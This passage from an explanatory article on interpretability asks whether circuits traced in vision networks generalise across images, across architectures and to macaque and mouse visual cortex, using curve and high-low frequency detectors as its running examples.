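The toy circle detector shows that averaging over patches loses information about where each arc is. Suppose a transformer feature responds in the same way as the detector, with each arc in its own patch. A circle and an evolute pattern contain the same eight arcs, so every arc feature has the same average activity for both pictures.

The connections differ, but the differences don't reveal the ring. On a circle, each arc feature adds 1 to the detector's total before the ReLU. On an evolute, each subtracts 1. The arch feature would therefore look excitatory in the circle's diagram and inhibitory in the evolute's, and neither diagram would show that an arch counts in favour of a circle at the top and against it at the bottom. On the tangle of wire, the contributions cancel and the connection disappears.

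Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that summing over positions can hide such cancellation. They start with a separate node for each position, then merge nodes, which reduces a typical graph for an image feature from about 10,000 nodes to around 1,000. They also keep a map of where each feature fired. For a particular picture of a circle, these maps would show arches at the top and bowls at the bottom. The unmerged graph would be more informative because it also contains the sign and size of each position's contribution. Comparing unmerged graphs for circles and evolutes could recover something like the grids of InceptionV1.

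### One image at a time

A weight in InceptionV1 applies to every picture, whereas most of these graphs describe a single picture. The residual replacement study compared circuits for pairs of photographs from the same category, using the 100 most important features in each layer. The circuits overlapped most in the later layers, where pictures of the same kind of object converge on the same features. They overlapped less in the early layers, so a line or curve that matters in one photograph of a clock may not matter in another. The researchers also warn that averaging the circuits of a category may not produce a meaningful circuit, since the network can reach the same answer by different routes for different photographs.

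Some findings do carry over to other images. The graffiti feature came from one photograph of a freight car, and removing it helped on others. Mazur and colleagues took two sets of features from a single graph, for the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", and suppressed them across 16 prompts. One set fired on the words for the bat itself, and suppressing it replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images. The other fired on related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing that set kept the object's shape but removed its identity in 87.5% of images, leaving a plain wooden stick, for example. These tests show that the features have similar effects in other cases, but checking whether the connections between them stay the same would require tracing the graph again for each new image.

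## Whether the same wiring appears in other networks and in brains

*Zoom In*'s third claim is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Features and circuits need separate evidence, because two networks can both contain circle detectors but build them differently. Even within InceptionV1, the earliest circle detector gets its input from edge detectors, while later ones get theirs from curve detectors. Finding a circle detector in another network therefore wouldn't show that it gets its input from curve detectors.

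Olah and colleagues say that to show that networks share features, researchers would have to characterise a feature carefully and show that the same one, not just something correlated with it, forms in many networks. To show that networks also share circuits, they say, researchers would have to find matching features in several layers of each network, then show that the weights between them have the same structure.

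Correlation is a weak test because different features often occur together. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs. The body detector fires on those 100, and the fur detector on the same 100 plus 20 of cats and rugs. Their correlation is 0.90, although only the fur detector fires on the cats and rugs. Their inputs would probably differ too, with fine textures feeding the fur detector and heads and legs feeding the body detector.

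If the claim that the same wiring appears across networks holds in its strongest form, researchers could catalogue visual features once, in something like a periodic table. If it is mostly false, they would have to study each important network from scratch.

### The same features in other networks

In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported finding curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. A couple of low-level features also appeared in InceptionV3, in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. They called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether these features were typical or exceptional.

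A year later, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reported that AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 each have a family of these detectors that covers all orientations, between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The similar depths are modest extra evidence, though people who expect a feature to form early will tend to look for it in early layers. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, the researchers found only candidate detectors, for three directions.

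For the article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues trained an ImageNet network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation. They based it loosely on InceptionV1 and did not tune it, so its accuracy was "abysmal". In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, it still learned analogues of InceptionV1's curve detectors, boundary detectors, divot detectors (for sharp curves that stick out) and oriented fur detectors (for fur that parts in a particular way).

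The design required the rotated copies but did not specify which features to copy. Training produced four families that the researchers already knew. They present this as a successful prediction and a useful check on whether they were fooling themselves. The prediction was rather loose, since the article introduces the experiment as an open question about whether such a network would learn the same features or something entirely different, and readers have to judge the resemblance from pictures. The network's poor accuracy suggests that these features do not depend on a network being good at its task.

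### Searching for shared neurons

Finding similar neurons by eye is impractical for large numbers of neurons, so other researchers have matched them automatically. *Convergent Learning* (2015) examined how closely two separately trained networks would match if the units of one were reordered. It paired units mainly by the correlation of their activity.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the idea to eight networks with different designs and training, including three that generate images. The method runs a generator and a recognition network on the same pictures, resizes their activity maps to the same grid, and correlates every pair of neurons across all pictures and positions. It keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five closest matches. A generator neuron counts as shared if it has partners in all the recognition networks. Clustering similar neurons typically left about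 50 shared concepts, such as contours, noses and the colour red, for a set of images.

Matching positions as well as pictures makes this stricter than the fur example, but it does not solve the problem. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, matched neurons in two networks both fired where the tongue would have been, so they may detect the surroundings in which tongues appear. The paper acknowledges this risk.

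Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted such neurons in vision networks with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's single best match. The number of shared neurons R grew more slowly than the total number of neurons N:

R = c × N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

If α is 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared neurons, so the shared fraction falls to about 40% of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so the trend can't be explained by larger networks offering more chances for a match.

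Dravid and colleagues attribute the slow growth to competition between features for space. They assume that the importance of the r-th most important feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1, and that a network's capacity to give features clean neurons grows in proportion to N. Extra capacity is then best divided between isolating new features and making already isolated ones cleaner, so the number of isolated features grows as N^(1/β). An α of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a β of about 1.7. The model also predicts that shared neurons become purer as networks grow. In OpenCLIP networks, shared neurons did become purer and the other neurons more mixed, according to a language model's judgements of each neuron's top 20 images, though top images alone give only a rough measure.

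On this account, two networks may share a feature even when a neuron in one has no counterpart in the other, because they may store the feature in different mixtures of neurons. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) looks for such features in the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs. At each training step, an autoencoder turns one network's activity into a common list of features and uses that list to approximate the activity of all three networks. The shared features include one for curves. Some of this sharing comes from the method itself, since training rewards features that work for every network. The method could also assign fur in one network and dog bodies in another to the same feature, if each predicts the other well enough. Thasarathan and colleagues partly address this mismatch by optimising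 a separate image for each network to activate the same feature, so that people can compare the images.

In the largest comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), Mahner, Lam and colleagues studied 162 networks. For each network, they measured how similarly the second-to-last layer represented 22,248 photographs of objects, and summarised those similarities with 50 dimensions. They then scored each dimension by how well it reappeared in the other networks, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The highest score was 0.54, well below the median agreement of 0.84 between repeated runs on a single network.

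People could not interpret 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most shared ones. The most shared dimensions mostly grouped objects by meaning, such as animals or food. Neither the networks' design nor their training data, size or accuracy explained which dimensions were shared. The unshared dimensions contributed about as much to a network's similarity structure as the shared ones did, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to generalise from one network. Interpretable features may therefore be the most likely to recur across networks, while much of the rest of a network is peculiar to it.

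### Comparing the weights

None of these searches examines connections. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* compares wiring most directly. As it did for InceptionV1, the paper factored the weights leading into high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, one factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and the two had nearly mirror-image patterns of weights.

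Networks could build these detectors from inputs that are already oriented, but all four networks arrange unoriented inputs on two sides. This shared wiring is better evidence than finding the detectors alone. However, the comparison covers only one kind of detector and one step between layers, and the researchers judged the match by eye.

There is less evidence that the wiring for circles appears in other networks. Olah and colleagues show the curve-to-circle weights only for InceptionV1. The circle detector that Hamblin and colleagues analyzed in AlexNet may not use curve detectors at all. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses a circuit of lines and curves to suggest that transformers and convolutional networks may share mechanisms, although the transformers' early features are more tied to single patches.

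Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared weights across whole layers instead of looking for particular circuits. The main obstacle is that the order of neurons is arbitrary. Suppose one network lists its arch detector before its bowl detector and another lists them the other way round. A later neuron with weights (1, −1) in the first network does the same job as one with weights (−1, 1) in the second, although the numbers look opposite. Guth and Ménard therefore find the rotation A that best turns one network's activity φ(x) into the other's, φ′(x):

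minimise ‖A φ(x) − φ′(x)‖², averaged over images x

If two later neurons do the same thing, their weights w and w′ should satisfy w′ ≈ A w. A can swap the arch and the bowl, but it can also mix neurons, which allows for features spread over several neurons.

An analysis of versions of VGG treated the spatial shapes of the weight grids separately from the weights between channels. From the second layer onwards, the grids in every network were combinations of the same few spatial patterns. These patterns hardly changed with the size of the window or the training photographs, and they appeared even in a network trained on random labels.

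Guth and Ménard fixed the spatial patterns in advance and trained only the weights between channels, so that they could compare those weights across networks. Networks trained on different sets of photographs had similar channel weights over a range of layers, though the similarity faded towards the last layers. The similarity between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is as close as sampling noise allows. Two networks trained on different random labels were much more similar to each other, up to the fifth layer.

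Two networks can use the same spatial patterns to connect different things, so a familiar shape in a weight diagram is weak evidence of a shared circuit. The similarity in channel weights is more relevant, but it describes whole populations. Guth and Ménard did not try to identify what individual patterns of channel weights detect, so their method can't show whether any of them detects a curve or a circle.

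### Curves and texture boundaries in animals

Brains learn from different data and by a different process than artificial networks do, so finding the same features in brains would be stronger evidence that those features are general than finding them in another network. Curves are the easiest feature to compare. *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey* reviews evidence that neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, can prefer a particular curvature and orientation. The earlier areas V1 and V2 contain neurons selective for the orientation of contours, so orientation comes before curvature, broadly as it does in InceptionV1.

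Tang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, imaged activity in V4 and found patches less than a millimetre wide where neurons preferred curved contours to straight ones. Within these patches, neurons that preferred circles and neurons that preferred particular curve orientations formed smaller clusters. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* found patches of about 300 micrometres made up almost entirely of neurons selective for curves, and others of neurons selective for corners. Both studies recorded responses, and neither the responses nor the neurons' proximity shows that the curve neurons feed the circle neurons.

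The Circuits team's evidence for combing (a response to lines perpendicular to the curve) in macaques comes from an experiment that optimised images to excite a single neuron in V4. One of the most effective images was a round shape with lines sticking out of it. The team calls this evidence weak.

High-low frequency detectors are a more interesting test because researchers described them in networks first. *Zoom In* mentions neuroscientists who thought these detectors might also exist in brains, and says that such a prediction, if successful, would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Ding, Tran and colleagues have since found something similar in mice (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026).

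Researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and trained convolutional networks to predict the responses of neurons in V1. For each neuron, they then generated 20 images that differed from each other as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of its maximum. When shown to the same mice the next day, these images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image. Many neurons had a receptive field in two parts, one that responded to a fixed pattern and another that responded to almost any piece of a certain texture. Both parts contributed to the response, since hiding the fixed part of the best image reduced it to 74% and hiding the textured part reduced it to 33%.

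In about 77% of the neurons, the textured part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues say this pattern closely parallels high-low frequency detectors. They also tested gratings placed inside and outside the outlines of birds, and 99.1% of the neurons preferred images containing a boundary. That test is less direct because it used the predictive networks rather than live mice.

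The match is close enough to support the idea of shared features, but it is not exact. In InceptionV1, the low-frequency factor responds to low frequencies at almost any angle, while the fixed part of a mouse neuron responds to a specific pattern. The earlier suggestion also did not specify a species, a brain area or a receptive field with one fixed part.

### Connections between mouse neurons

The same study is one of the few that provide evidence about wiring in a brain. It used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with an electron microscope reconstruction of the connections between its neurons. Ding and colleagues examined 19 neurons and 570 others that received connections from them, forming 706 connected pairs. They compared these with pairs of neurons whose branches run close together without forming a synapse, because neurons whose branches never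 meet cannot connect.

Connected neurons preferred more similar images than control pairs did, with an average similarity of 0.06 compared with 0.03. The receiving neurons also tended to respond to a wider variety of images than the neurons that fed them. Ding and colleagues measured this variety on a scale where an idealised cell that responds only to an edge at an exact position scores 0 and one that still responds when the edge shifts scores 1. Variety rose by an average of 0.16 from the sending neuron to the receiving one in connected pairs, and by 0.14 in control pairs. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it comes from only 19 sending neurons.

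Both findings have rough counterparts in InceptionV1. Early curve detectors excite later ones of similar orientation, and complex Gabor detectors become less sensitive to position by adding up simpler filters. But many kinds of circuit would produce such tendencies, and the mouse connections run within a single layer of cortex rather than from one stage of processing to the next. The analysis also includes only excitatory neurons, so it cannot reveal inhibition like the kind that helps keep an artificial curve detector from responding to the opposite curve.

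To test the high-low frequency circuit, researchers would need to reconstruct many of the inputs to one two-part neuron and check whether the inputs that prefer high frequencies cover one side of its receptive field. Ding and colleagues expect more complete reconstructions to let researchers test how several inputs jointly produce the two parts.
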